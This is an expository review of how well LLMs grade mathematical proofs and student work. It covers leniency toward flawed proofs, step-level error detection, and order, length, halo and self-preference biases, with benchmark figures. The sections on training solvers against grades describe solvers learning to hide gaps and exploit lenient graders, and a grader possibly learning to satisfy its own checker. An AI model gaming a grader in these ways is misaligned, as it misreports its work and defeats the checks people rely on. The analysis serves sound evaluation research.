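Misread handwriting can turn a correct step into a false one. One student at Irvine, summing a series, correctly divided 8/27 by 1 − 2/3 to get 8/9. The minus sign was faint, and a version of the transcription program Mathpix read the divisor as the mixed number 1⅔. That would make the quotient 8/45, so a grader who saw only the transcript would find an error that the student never made. Another Mathpix transcript of the same solution contained different mistakes, and the student lost a point because of them. GPT-4.1-mini used the surrounding steps to read the page correctly. Using context in this way sometimes led it to correct students' real mistakes too, but after Yu and colleagues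 told it not to, they saw this in less than 2% of their samples.

A third cause is that teachers follow conventions that aren't in the rubric. In the proof course, o3-mini often found real errors but treated them as more serious than the assistants did. It also lowered grades for skipped steps that the course allowed, and sometimes for methods that differed from the instructor's, despite an instruction in capital letters in its prompt that the solutions did not have to match.

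Another such convention is giving credit for work that follows correctly from an early mistake. At ETH Zurich, one assistant gave a student points for steps that followed correctly from a sign error. A grader that compared every line with the reference solution would reject all of those steps. This may also help explain why o3-mini agreed with people so rarely on the last part of the proof question, since the later parts depended on the earlier ones.

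The level of the scores can matter too, because a grader has much more room to mark too low than too high when students average 90%. GPT-5 fit this pattern at ETH Zurich, where it was generous to weak exams and slightly harsh on strong ones. Teachers can address the other causes by writing down which steps students may skip and how to treat follow-on errors, then comparing the LLM's grades with their own on a few answers.

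### What educational testing asks for

Testing organisations usually compare a machine's agreement with human scorers to the agreement between two human scorers. The Institute of Education Sciences' *NAEP Math Item Automated Scoring Data Challenge Results* (2023) describes a competition to score open-ended answers from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US school test. The main measure was quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). The summary highlights results where the machine agreed with a human scorer as well as two human scorers agreed with each other. The summary also calls for a fairness analysis to check the scoring for bias.

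The other common approach is to set a fixed minimum, such as the QWK of 0.70 in the guideline that Ospanov and colleagues cite. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*, about the state's school tests, uses QWK together with exact agreement and the standardised mean difference. The standardised mean difference is the gap between the machine's and the human scorers' averages, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. It can reveal a grader that is consistently too harsh.

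Measured against agreement between human graders, o3-mini clearly fell short in the proof course, while GPT-4's step labels came close on much easier material. The discrete mathematics exam can't be judged by this standard, but its low exact agreement and weak correlations still give teachers good reason to check every grade before it counts.

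## Leniency: flawed solutions that LLM graders pass

An LLM grader is lenient if it gives higher scores than experts do, especially to flawed work. One way to measure leniency is to subtract the experts' average score, or their overall pass rate, from the grader's. Another is the leniency rate, the share of flawed proofs (those that experts failed) that the grader passes.

A grader's overall pass rate can be close to the experts' even when it passes many flawed proofs. In *QEDBENCH*, experts passed 67.7% of the proofs and DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2%, the closest of the seven graders, but it passed 39.6% of the flawed proofs. It also failed 12.3% of the proofs that experts had passed, which offset most of the effect of its leniency on the overall rate. With 272 problems and five solvers, those rates mean that it passed about 174 flawed proofs and failed about 113 sound ones, so it passed only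 about 61 more proofs than the experts did.

### An early warning from the 2025 USAMO

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on the six problems of the 2025 USAMO, with four attempts at each problem. Two experts graded every solution. The researchers then tried three LLM graders, giving them the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a graded answer. The table gives average totals out of 42 for five of the solvers and for all 11.

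| Solver | Experts | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 12.6 | 12.0 | 15.2 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.3 | 19.6 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 9.1 | 15.1 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 7.1 | 18.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 17.1 | 19.5 |
| Average of all 11 | 4.6 | 9.4 | 17.5 | 18.7 |

o3-mini gave its own solutions about 22 times as many points as the experts did. The ratio is so high partly because the experts gave almost nothing, but the inflation was also large in points. QwQ gained 22.6 points, more than half of the maximum.

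Subtracting a constant would not have corrected these grades, because the inflation differed so much between solvers. QwQ ranked near the bottom under the experts' grading but first under o3-mini's. Petrov and colleagues suggest that QwQ's simpler solutions were easier for the grader to interpret. o4-mini's grades were much closer to the experts' overall, although they favoured solutions by OpenAI models.

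### Seven graders on university proofs

*QEDBENCH*, from February 2026, is a much larger test. Its problems come from textbooks and graduate qualifying exams in ten fields, and the researchers reworded them so that models could not simply recall a solution. Its 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading proofs in their own research areas. Two of them graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. A proof passes if it scores at least 0.9 out of 1.

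Llama 4 Maverick was the most lenient grader. It passed 90.2% of all the proofs and 74.8% of the flawed ones, and its average score was 0.901, against the experts' 0.795. Qwen 2.5 Max averaged 0.878 and Gemini 3.0 Pro 0.855. GPT-5.2 Pro had the average closest to the experts', at 0.830, but it still passed 38.0% of the flawed proofs. None of the seven graders could therefore be trusted to reject flawed proofs, though newer models have since outperformed all of them.

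The experts were sometimes generous too. One problem asked for a symmetric Venn diagram made of identical convex polygons. An expert found a result that rules out such a construction, called Claude Sonnet 4.5's solution wrong, and still gave it 0.75. If experts often did this, the LLM graders inflated scores by more than the averages show.

### Where graders were lenient, and where they were harsh

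Inflation varied a lot between fields and was highest in combinatorics, where Llama 4 Maverick gave 0.36 more than the experts on average and Qwen 2.5 Max gave 0.30 more. DeepSeek-V3's highest inflation in any field was 0.20, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 0.18. These four numbers, which appear in the paper's abstract, are for single fields and are not overall averages. Llama 4 Maverick's overall inflation was only about 0.11.

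In complex analysis, Grok 4 scored proofs 0.15 lower than the experts did, and DeepSeek-V3 0.14 lower. The researchers attribute this to experts accepting implicit steps in standard integrals, while the LLM graders required each step to be derived. Grok 4 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were also slightly harsh in algorithms, by 0.07 and 0.05.

The researchers conclude that graders are misled by arguments about discrete structures, which often require building a new object instead of following a standard procedure. They may be right, but average inflation also depends on how many proofs are flawed. A grader that gave every proof full marks would show no inflation in a field where every proof deserved them. In differential equations, two of the solvers passed every problem. In combinatorics, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 27.3% and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passed 9.1%, so a lenient grader had far more chances to inflate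 a score. Leniency rates for each field would distinguish the two explanations.

Some fields also have few problems. Combinatorics may have only 11, since its reported pass rates are all multiples of one eleventh.

### Why a stricter rubric did not help much

The *QEDBENCH* figures so far come from the expert rubric. The table shows how the graders did with the stricter, course-specific rubric. The harshness rate is the share of expert-passed proofs that the grader failed.

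| Grader | Leniency rate | Harshness rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 34.4% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 16.1% |
| Grok 4 | 39.4% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 41.1% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 59.5% | 6.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1% | 3.4% |

The change lowered the leniency rate by 3.6 percentage points for GPT-5.2 Pro, 4.5 for DeepSeek-V3 and 2.7 for Llama 4 Maverick. However, DeepSeek-V3's harshness rate, previously 12.3%, rose, and GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.67. The researchers call this "rubric insensitivity" and argue that a model's own standard for a good proof overrides its instructions.

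That conclusion is probably too strong, because the experts graded only with the expert rubric. A grader that applied the stricter rubric perfectly would fail some proofs the experts had passed, which would count as harshness and lower the correlation. The leniency rates are better evidence, because every grader in the table still passed at least a third of the flawed proofs, even though a stricter rubric should have made them easier to reject.

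The coarse scale was not to blame either. When the researchers asked for a simple pass or fail, the lenient graders stayed lenient.

### Finding the wrong step

A grader can fail a flawed proof for the wrong reason, so researchers also test whether it can find the mistake. In *ProcessBench* (2024), the grader reads a solution in numbered steps and must identify the first wrong step, or answer −1 if there is none. The test covers only the first error because later steps may follow logically from a false one, and whether such steps are correct is debatable. The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that ProcessBench has 3,400 cases and that, in early results, the open-weight model QwQ-32B-Preview rivalled GPT-4o but fell short of OpenAI's o1-mini.

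Researchers still use the test. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* used it to compare ways of training step-level graders. A model trained on large amounts of step-by-step labels did best overall, while a model trained on pseudo-labels, a cheap substitute, did very badly.

A grader can identify the faulty step in a solution without understanding the mistake. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a grader that correctly picked out the faulty step in a problem about handshakes, then gave 22 as the corrected answer when the right answer was 12. The paper therefore requires a valid correction as well.

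*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, October 2025) is a harder test. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, and human experts spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. They marked 780 steps as wrong, each of which contained a mistake, lacked sufficient support or relied on an earlier mistake.

The main score, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of correct items a grader accepts and the share of wrong items it catches. Pandit and colleagues also publish the ordinary average of the two shares, so a reader can calculate each share from the two scores. The table gives these shares for single steps and the balanced F1 for identifying the first error.

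| Grader | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | First error, balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 52.5 |
| o3 | 95% | 62% | 57.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% | 2.5 |

The weak graders accepted nearly everything. Llama-3.3-70B had scored a respectable 58.0 on the easier solutions in *ProcessBench*, but that score did not predict its performance here. GPT-5 was the best of the 29 graders, scoring 69.7 for identifying the first error.

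Asking for a verdict on every step, instead of only the position of the first error, raised GPT-5's score to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, but it made several weaker graders worse. More reasoning also helped GPT-OSS-120B, which improved from 61.5 to 74.6 on single steps between its lowest and highest reasoning settings. But a majority vote over as many as 16 quick runs of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B made almost no difference. Pandit and colleagues think this is because a grader has to work through a proof in order, so repeated quick readings can't replace a careful one.

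### Does good writing fool the grader?

One proposed cause of leniency is that graders mistake fluent writing for sound argument. In one extreme example from *QEDBENCH*, a solution restated the theorem and broke off mid-word while introducing a proof of both directions. Five LLM graders gave it between 0.5 and 0.75. In another, GPT-5.2 Pro gave up to 0.5 to solutions that consisted of the problem and an error message. Experts gave such fragments 0. The LLM scores are too low to pass, so they inflate a grader's average without affecting its leniency rate.

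The researchers also measured how densely each proof used LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset formulas. Denser proofs got higher scores from Qwen 2.5 Max (a correlation of 0.17) and Llama 4 Maverick (0.16). The effect is small, since a correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in scores. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency but still passed 38% of flawed proofs, so LaTeX density can't be the whole explanation for leniency.

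An experiment that changes only the wording gives stronger evidence. *QEDBENCH* cites Zhao and colleagues (2025), who got LLM graders to accept wrong responses by adding openers such as "Thought process:". These openers add nothing to the argument, so the wording itself must have swayed the graders.

### Does the grader fill the gaps itself?

An LLM grader may fill in a condition missing from the proof of a familiar theorem instead of marking the omission as an error. One *QEDBENCH* problem concerns the dual of a graph drawn in the plane without crossings, which has one vertex for each region of the drawing. The dual should have as many regions as the original has vertices, but this holds only if the original is connected. If the original is two vertices with no edge between them, the drawing has one region, so the dual is a single vertex and has one region instead of two. All five solvers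 ignored the condition, and the expert gave each proof 0.5. A Claude model gave one of these proofs 0.9 and praised its construction.

In another problem, about dividing a cut in a graph into minimal cuts, GPT-5 Pro assumed that the graph was finite. The theorem also covers infinite graphs, so the expert gave the solution 0.25. GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro all gave it full marks.

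Pandit and colleagues found the same pattern when they read the verdicts of Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight ByteDance model. It accepted a claim about a whole polynomial that the solver had proved at only one point, and a proof by cases that left out a case.

These examples fit gap-filling, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the grader failed to detect that the condition mattered. The scores look the same either way. The graders' explanations don't settle the question, because in the main *QEDBENCH* runs the graders had to give a bare score before their reasons.

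In some other runs, the graders could write an analysis before choosing a score, and they often described a serious flaw but still gave a generous score. GPT-5.2 Pro did something similar on a problem in mathematical analysis that asked for a function belonging to one function space but to none of the related ones. It explained that the solver's function failed for half of the cases and could not be repaired as proposed, yet gave the solution 0.5. A cap on the score might fix a grade like this, but better error detection would not, because the grader had already found the flaw.

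### Agreeing with whatever the prompt contains

Agreeableness is a tendency to accept what a prompt presents as true. *QEDBENCH* cites a study by Jain and colleagues (2025) in which LLM graders recognised more than 96% of correct outputs but rejected fewer than 25% of invalid ones. Agreeableness would produce this imbalance, but so would fluent writing and gap-filling.

*BrokenMath* (2025) tests whether models try to prove false theorems. Its researchers used a language model to turn advanced competition theorems into plausible false versions, which an expert checked, and then asked models to prove them. An LLM grader sorted the responses into four categories, ranging from trying to prove the false statement to disproving it and recovering the original theorem. *QEDBENCH* summarises the finding as models confidently inventing rigorous-looking proofs of false theorems. Because the test evaluated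 these models as solvers, it shows where convincing flawed proofs come from but doesn't directly show that graders accept them.

A few false statements got into the *QEDBENCH* problem set, including one in abstract algebra. Some solvers "proved" it by inventing false properties, such as that every ideal of polynomials in two variables has a single generator (the ideal generated by x and y does not). The experts gave these solutions 0 or 0.25, while nearly every LLM grader gave 0.9.

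In the other case, a problem asked for a proof that two conditions together are equivalent to a graph having a unique minimum spanning tree, but one direction of the claim is false. Some solvers gave a valid counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 agreed that the counterexample was right, but reduced the score to 0.75 because the solver had not proved the statement as set. Gemini 3.0 Pro took off 0.1 for a similar reason. Neither good writing nor a habit of filling gaps would lead a grader to penalise a correct solution, so this looks like deference to the prompt. It could also be obedience to the instructions, which told the graders to follow the rubric exclusively. In either case, organisers should tell graders what to do when a problem is false.

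### When the grade trains the solver

Leniency does more damage when a solver learns from the grades. In reinforcement learning, training makes the solver more likely to write the kind of proof that scored well. Suppose a solver can't complete a proof. It gets 0 if it admits this, but if it hides the gap from a grader that passes 38% of flawed proofs, it gets full marks 38% of the time. Training will then make hiding gaps more common and favour the most effective ways of doing it, so the leniency rate is likely to rise. The summary of *QEDBENCH* for an ICML workshop warns that a system without a reliable checker "will optimize for persuasive mistakes", though the researchers did not measure this effect.

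A strict pass-or-fail grade has a different drawback, since it gives no credit for a nearly correct proof. On their ICLR 2026 poster, Ma and colleagues describe an IMO proof worth 6 points out of 7 that a pass-or-fail grader rejected over a wrong inequality and a false side claim. A solver would have learned nothing from that grade about how close it came. Partial credit provides that information, but the solver may then learn to collect points for an impressive set-up.

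### DeepSeekMath-V2: checking the criticisms

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, tried to train a grader that a solver could not easily fool. They collected 17,503 problems from olympiads and similar contests, generated proofs, and had experts score a sample as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The grader had to list each proof's flaws and then score it. If it used the right format, its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's.

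A grader can earn this reward in full by giving a flawed proof the correct low score, even if it invents the flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the grader's criticisms and used the ratings to train a second model, which checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. They multiplied the grader's reward by this model's rating. The average rating then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grader's scores stayed just as accurate. Since the second model supplied both the reward and the measurement, some of that rise could come from the grader learning to write criticisms that this model rates highly, whether or not they are accurate.

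The solver writes a proof and then assesses its own work. Its reward, again provided that the format is right, is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its self-score × quality of its self-criticism.

The grader scores the proof and also judges the solver's self-assessment. If the grader spots the flaws in a worthless proof, the solver gets up to 0.24 for admitting them and nothing for claiming success. If the grader usually missed them, claiming success would score higher, so the incentive to be honest depends on a strict grader.

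As the solver improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the grader needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues generated many independent analyses of each new proof and used further model runs to check every reported flaw. If enough of the analyses giving the lowest score were confirmed, the proof received that score. It received a 1 only if no reported flaw was confirmed, and unclear cases went to experts or were dropped. This guards against leniency because a few confirmed criticisms outweigh any number of favourable analyses. In the last two rounds of training, the procedure replaced human labels entirely.

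For the hardest problems, the finished model kept 64 candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times and rewrote the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Experts then graded the top proofs. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks. The expert grades are much better evidence than the paper's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems, which relied on DeepSeek's own grader.

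### QED-Nano: marking schemes as reward

*QED-Nano*, from April 2026, used a simpler method to train a solver with only 4 billion parameters. Gemini 3 Pro wrote marking schemes for about 5,000 olympiad problems. The schemes also list claims that earn nothing and errors that cap the score, which makes it harder to earn marks for an empty set-up. The solver first learned to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. It then wrote 16 proofs per problem, and GPT-OSS-20B scored them from 0 to 7 using the schemes.

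The table gives each version's percentage score. Gemini 3 Pro graded the proofs for the first two tests, while the third has only final answers.

| Version | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 4B model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After training on grades | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| With about 22 times as much text per problem | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
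| Gemini 3 Pro, for comparison | 58.7 | 66.7 | 83.2 |

Training on grades added 11.6 points on ProofBench but almost nothing on IMO-ProofBench, where imitation had already produced most of the gain. ProofBench uses the same kind of marking scheme as the training, so the solver might have learned to satisfy that kind of scheme. But the solver also gained 10 points on final answers, which persuasive writing can't improve, so at least part of the progress was real.

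An experienced evaluator read a sample of the proofs and found no clear sign that the solver had learned to exploit the Gemini 3 Pro grader. The grader was occasionally a little generous, and it seriously overrated one proof, a long IMO geometry calculation with an algebraic error and too many gaps. This is reassuring about the test scores, but a solver is most likely to exploit the grader it trained with, which was GPT-OSS-20B. In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-OSS-20B missed about 43% of wrong steps at its highest reasoning setting, though without a marking scheme.

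The evaluator found QED-Nano's proofs well structured and easy to follow, but they relied heavily on computation, especially in geometry. The researchers think current reinforcement learning probably encourages this style. Their marking schemes gave points for correct progress and none for elegance, so training did not reward shorter arguments.

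## Other biases: blurred criteria, order, length, authorship and repeated runs

Besides being lenient, an LLM grader can give scores that depend on things that should not affect them, such as the order of two solutions, their length or the author's name. Its judgment of one criterion can also influence its score for another. Researchers usually test for such a bias by changing one feature of a solution or prompt and checking which scores change.

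### The halo effect: four scores or one?

A halo effect occurs when a grader's overall impression of a solution pulls the scores for every criterion in the same direction. Psychologists first described it in human raters, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites work by Thorndike from 1920 and Cooper from 1981. If the effect is strong, the scores for completeness, clarity, optimality and rigour all measure little more than the grader's overall impression.

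A simple first check is to correlate the scores for different criteria across many solutions. The invented correlations below are for two graders that scored the same 100 solutions.

| Pair of criteria | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness and clarity | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Completeness and optimality | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Completeness and rigour | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Clarity and optimality | 0.94 | 0.25 |
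| Clarity and rigour | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Optimality and rigour | 0.92 | 0.05 |

When four criteria have the same correlation r with each other, a single combined score captures (1 + 3r)/4 of their variation. For Grader A, that is about 96%, so the separate scores add almost no information. For Grader B, a single score would capture only about half.

High correlations don't prove a halo, because good solvers may write solutions that are good in every respect. A stronger test is to plant a flaw that should affect only one criterion. In the proof that √2 is irrational, a false reason for "p is even" should lower the score for rigour. Using the letter k for two different numbers should lower clarity, and adding a correct but pointless calculation should lower optimality. Suppose the false reason lowers rigour by 20 points, but also clarity by 12 and optimality by 10. The wording is as clear and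 the method as short as before, so the drops in clarity and optimality are due to the halo.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, applied the correlation check to Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions on general topics. Four LLM graders compared each answer with a baseline model's answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. The prompt included an instruction not to mix criteria, but the rank correlations between most pairs of criteria, averaged over the four graders, were above 0.93.

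Some of that correlation may be real, because the answers came from models as different as GPT-4 and OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 whose answers were probably bad in most respects. The definitions in the prompt also overlapped. Correctness included following instructions about style, and according to the prompt, short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness. A grader that followed these definitions would produce correlated scores even without a halo effect.

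Feuer and colleagues also tested whether the five scores explained the overall verdict. They fitted the equation

overall verdict = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + … + β₅ × style + error,

along with a version that allowed for curves and interactions. The scores explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, but less than 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B in its worst set-up. A grader can therefore score five criteria and then give a verdict that has little to do with them. Anyone who wants a total should probably have a program calculate it from the separate scores.

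Human raters also show the halo effect, possibly more strongly than LLM graders. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared LLM graders with trained human raters on two sets of school essays. It measured the halo effect as the correlation that remained between scores on different criteria after a statistical model accounted for essay quality and grader severity.

| Essay set | Median LLM grader | Two human raters |
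|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

An earlier comparison in the same study, which used different essays for people and models, gave the opposite result. The result also depends heavily on the statistical model, since the same human raters scored between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them on their own. Sunkavalli therefore leaves open whether people or models have the stronger halo effect.

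For proofs, the best evidence suggests that presentation affects how graders judge correctness. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs with the largest disagreements over the score, all of at least 4 points out of 7. In 80% of them, a sophisticated presentation hid a fundamental logical error. Untidy writing may have the opposite effect. In their study of the 2025 USAMO, Petrov and colleagues found that o3-mini gave notably lower scores to solutions by Grok 3 and Flash-Thinking than to those by other models. They suspect that o3-mini misgraded these solutions because the two models often presented several at once or set them out chaotically.

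In *MC-NEST*, GPT-4o gave all four scores in one reply, but the published averages aren't enough to tell whether there was a halo effect. They all lie between 77.50 and 89.28, which may be because the solutions probably all had correct answers. Completeness has the highest average in every row and optimality the lowest, but this doesn't rule out a halo effect. A grader that always gave completeness 8 points more than optimality would also rank completeness higher, even though the two scores would have a correlation of exactly 1.

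The main remedy is to score each criterion in a separate request. When Sunkavalli tried this with six cheaper models, the halo shrank for five of them, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Scoring four criteria this way takes four requests, though. Some halo also remains, because the grader still sees the whole solution each time. Scores from the two methods shouldn't be mixed, because Feuer and colleagues found that separate scoring changed the raw numbers considerably, although it mostly preserved the ranking of the models.

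Separate requests also can't fix overlapping definitions. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), an LLM grader assigned each failure by 12 models to a single category. Half of the failures fitted more than one category, so the result depended on which category the grader tested first. Swapping two of the tests changed the most common type of failure for 11 of the 12 models. Completeness and rigour can overlap in the same way. Adding criteria may make this worse, because every new criterion creates more ways for criteria to interfere with each other (*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, 2026).

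### Position bias: which solution comes first

In pairwise grading, position bias is a preference for the solution in a particular place in the prompt. Submitting each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, tests for this bias. If the grader picks the first solution in both runs, it has chosen a different solution each time, so its verdicts are inconsistent.

Such contradictions are common. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) used 1,120 pairs of answers and found them in 25.3% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama-3-8B. Picking winners at random would produce contradictions only half the time, so Llama-3-8B was less consistent than chance. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers advertising in chatbot answers, eight graders failed the swap test in 31.4% of cases on average, and even the best failed in 24.4%.

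A grader may change its verdict after a swap for reasons other than order, such as being undecided between two similar answers or reacting to a trivial change in the text. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tested how often making the wording slightly informal changed a grader's verdict. One Llama model changed its verdict in 12% of cases, and a more robust GPT model did so in around 2%. A swap test therefore needs a baseline, such as the rate of changed verdicts when the order stays the same.

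The direction of the contradictions also helps distinguish position bias from chance, because random contradictions should favour the first and second positions about equally. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted them for three graders of text summaries.

| Grader | Contradictory pairs | Chose the first answer both times | Chose the second answer both times | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
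| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had a strong bias towards the second answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash contradicted itself much less often, and its estimated bias was near zero in a statistical model that combined all the verdicts.

Scoring one solution at a time doesn't entirely avoid order bias, because the prompt may list the possible scores in a particular order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) rotated the descriptions of five scores so that each appeared equally often in every place. An unbiased grader would choose each place 20% of the time, but the graders chose some places more often than others, and which ones depended on the model. Spreading ten runs over ten orders evens out the effect. Compared with ten runs in the usual order, this detectably improved agreement with people in 8 of 12 comparisons and never made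 it worse. The gains came from the graders with the strongest bias.

The standard remedy for order bias in pairwise grading is to compare each pair in both orders and declare a winner only if the verdicts match. This doubles the number of comparisons, and a grader with strong order bias will leave many pairs undecided.

These measurements come from summaries, advertisements and other general text, so the rates may differ for proofs. The *MC-NEST* prompt always puts the human solution before the machine's, and swapping them would have been an easy check for order bias.

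### Length bias: padding that earns points

A grader has a length bias if it scores solutions higher just because they are longer. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher can pad a solution by restating the goal and repeating each result in different words, then have the grader score both versions. The scores for completeness and rigour should stay the same, but clarity may change a little and optimality may fall.

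Correlating length with score is easier, but the result can be very misleading. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and grade all the answers. Among answers to the same question, length and score correlated at about 0.6 to 0.7. This need not indicate bias, because an answer that leaves out half the required steps is both shorter and worse. When Lin compared the writers with each other, the results showed no sign that the graders rewarded length.

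The graders in this study had a rubric, usually with an official answer, so they could check for specific content. Mathematics was only one of the eight subjects covered. The result is encouraging for teachers who provide an answer key, but it is weak evidence about prompts that only ask for a clarity score from 0 to 100.

*Skewed Score* (2025) describes a way to estimate length bias without writing padded versions. It fits a regression to many pairwise verdicts, with one term for the two models being compared and another for the difference in length. The length term can differ between human and LLM graders, and a larger term for the LLM means that it rewards length more than people do. The paper demonstrates the method on an illustrative case. The method needs enough data to separate length from quality, which is difficult if the best solver always writes the longest proofs.

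Good agreement with human labels doesn't rule out a length bias, because people's preferences can also follow length. Chen and colleagues found that rules that ignored the quality being judged could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public test sets. Some of a grader's agreement with human labels could therefore come from surface features such as length and formatting.

ProofRank's shortened proofs offer a convenient test for length bias in grading mathematical solutions. A grader without this bias should give the long and short versions of a proof the same score for correctness. A person would first have to check that the short version still has every necessary step, since a missing step would justify a lower score.

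One remedy is to have the grader score the shortened version of every solution. The result would then depend on a second model, which might repair or damage the argument while shortening it. Telling the grader to ignore length is simpler, but only repeating the padding test would show whether the instruction works.

### Self-preference: a model that grades its own work

Self-preference means that a model scores its own solutions, or those of its model family, higher than they deserve. A strong model that prefers its own proofs is not necessarily biased, because those proofs may be better.

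Panickssery and colleagues studied self-preference on summarisation tasks in 2024. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that early tests like theirs did not separate bias from real differences in quality. A model whose answers are always better than a much weaker model's should always prefer its own.

Expert grades make the distinction possible. A reasonable measure is

self-preference = (own grade − expert grade on the model's own solutions) − (own grade − expert grade on other solutions).

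If a model gives its own proofs 6 points where experts give 5, and other proofs 4 where experts give 3, it scores both one point too high, so its self-preference is 0.

The 2025 USAMO results show why the second half of the formula is needed. o3-mini overrated its own solutions by 18.6 points out of 42, but it also overrated those of the other ten solvers by about 14 on average, a difference of about 5 points. Even that difference may not be bias towards itself, because o3-mini's solutions were among the worst, so their scores had more room to be inflated.

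Petrov and colleagues also tested whether graders favoured solutions by OpenAI models in general. They calculated how far each grader's scores differed from the experts' for OpenAI and non-OpenAI solutions, then shuffled the labels at random to see how large a gap chance could produce. OpenAI's o4-mini clearly favoured OpenAI solutions. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 also favoured them, by 8.1%, while OpenAI's o3-mini gave them 3.7% fewer points. A bias towards models from the grader's own company can't explain all of these results, and the graders may instead have reacted to the way OpenAI models write.

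*The Open Proof Corpus* has more proofs and a simpler measure. Every grader except Qwen3-235B judged its own proofs less accurately than other models' proofs. This may not reflect favouritism, since a grader could also be too harsh on itself. A likely reason for the lower accuracy is that a model tends to repeat the mistakes it made in writing a proof when it checks that proof. Petrov and colleagues cite this weakness as a reason for building ProofRank from problems with known final answers.

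*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) supports that explanation. It uses tasks with checkable answers and counts a preference as harmful only if the model favours its own wrong answer. Harmful self-preference was most persistent on tasks the model did badly, and it decreased when the grader reasoned at length before giving its verdict.

An official answer may also help. Lin found no sign that GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5 favoured its own model family when grading the exam answers with a rubric.

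The most obvious remedy is to use a grader from another family. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports that graders from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as graders from the same family, after adjusting for how each grader used the scale. Three models from one company are therefore less independent than they look. Using a different family prevents a model from grading its own solutions, but the grader may still be biased, as Claude 3.7's preference for OpenAI solutions shows.

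### Naming the author

What a grader is told about the author might also affect its grade, as it does with people. Some mathematicians, for example, judged a proof more critically when they thought a student had written it. The human raters for *The Open Proof Corpus* did not see which model had written each proof.

The labels in the *MC-NEST* prompt could have raised or lowered the scores. GPT-4o might give the machine's solution a lower score because of its label, or because it treats the human solution as a standard that any other method fails to meet. It might also give the machine's solution a higher score because the label names a specialised method.

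A fair test would grade each solution under both labels. If a solution gets 84 when labelled as a machine's and 88 when labelled as a person's, and nothing else changes, the 4-point difference comes from the label, apart from random variation between runs. The human solution always comes first in this prompt, so a position bias could look like an authorship bias. To separate the two, the order has to vary independently of the labels, which makes four prompts per pair.

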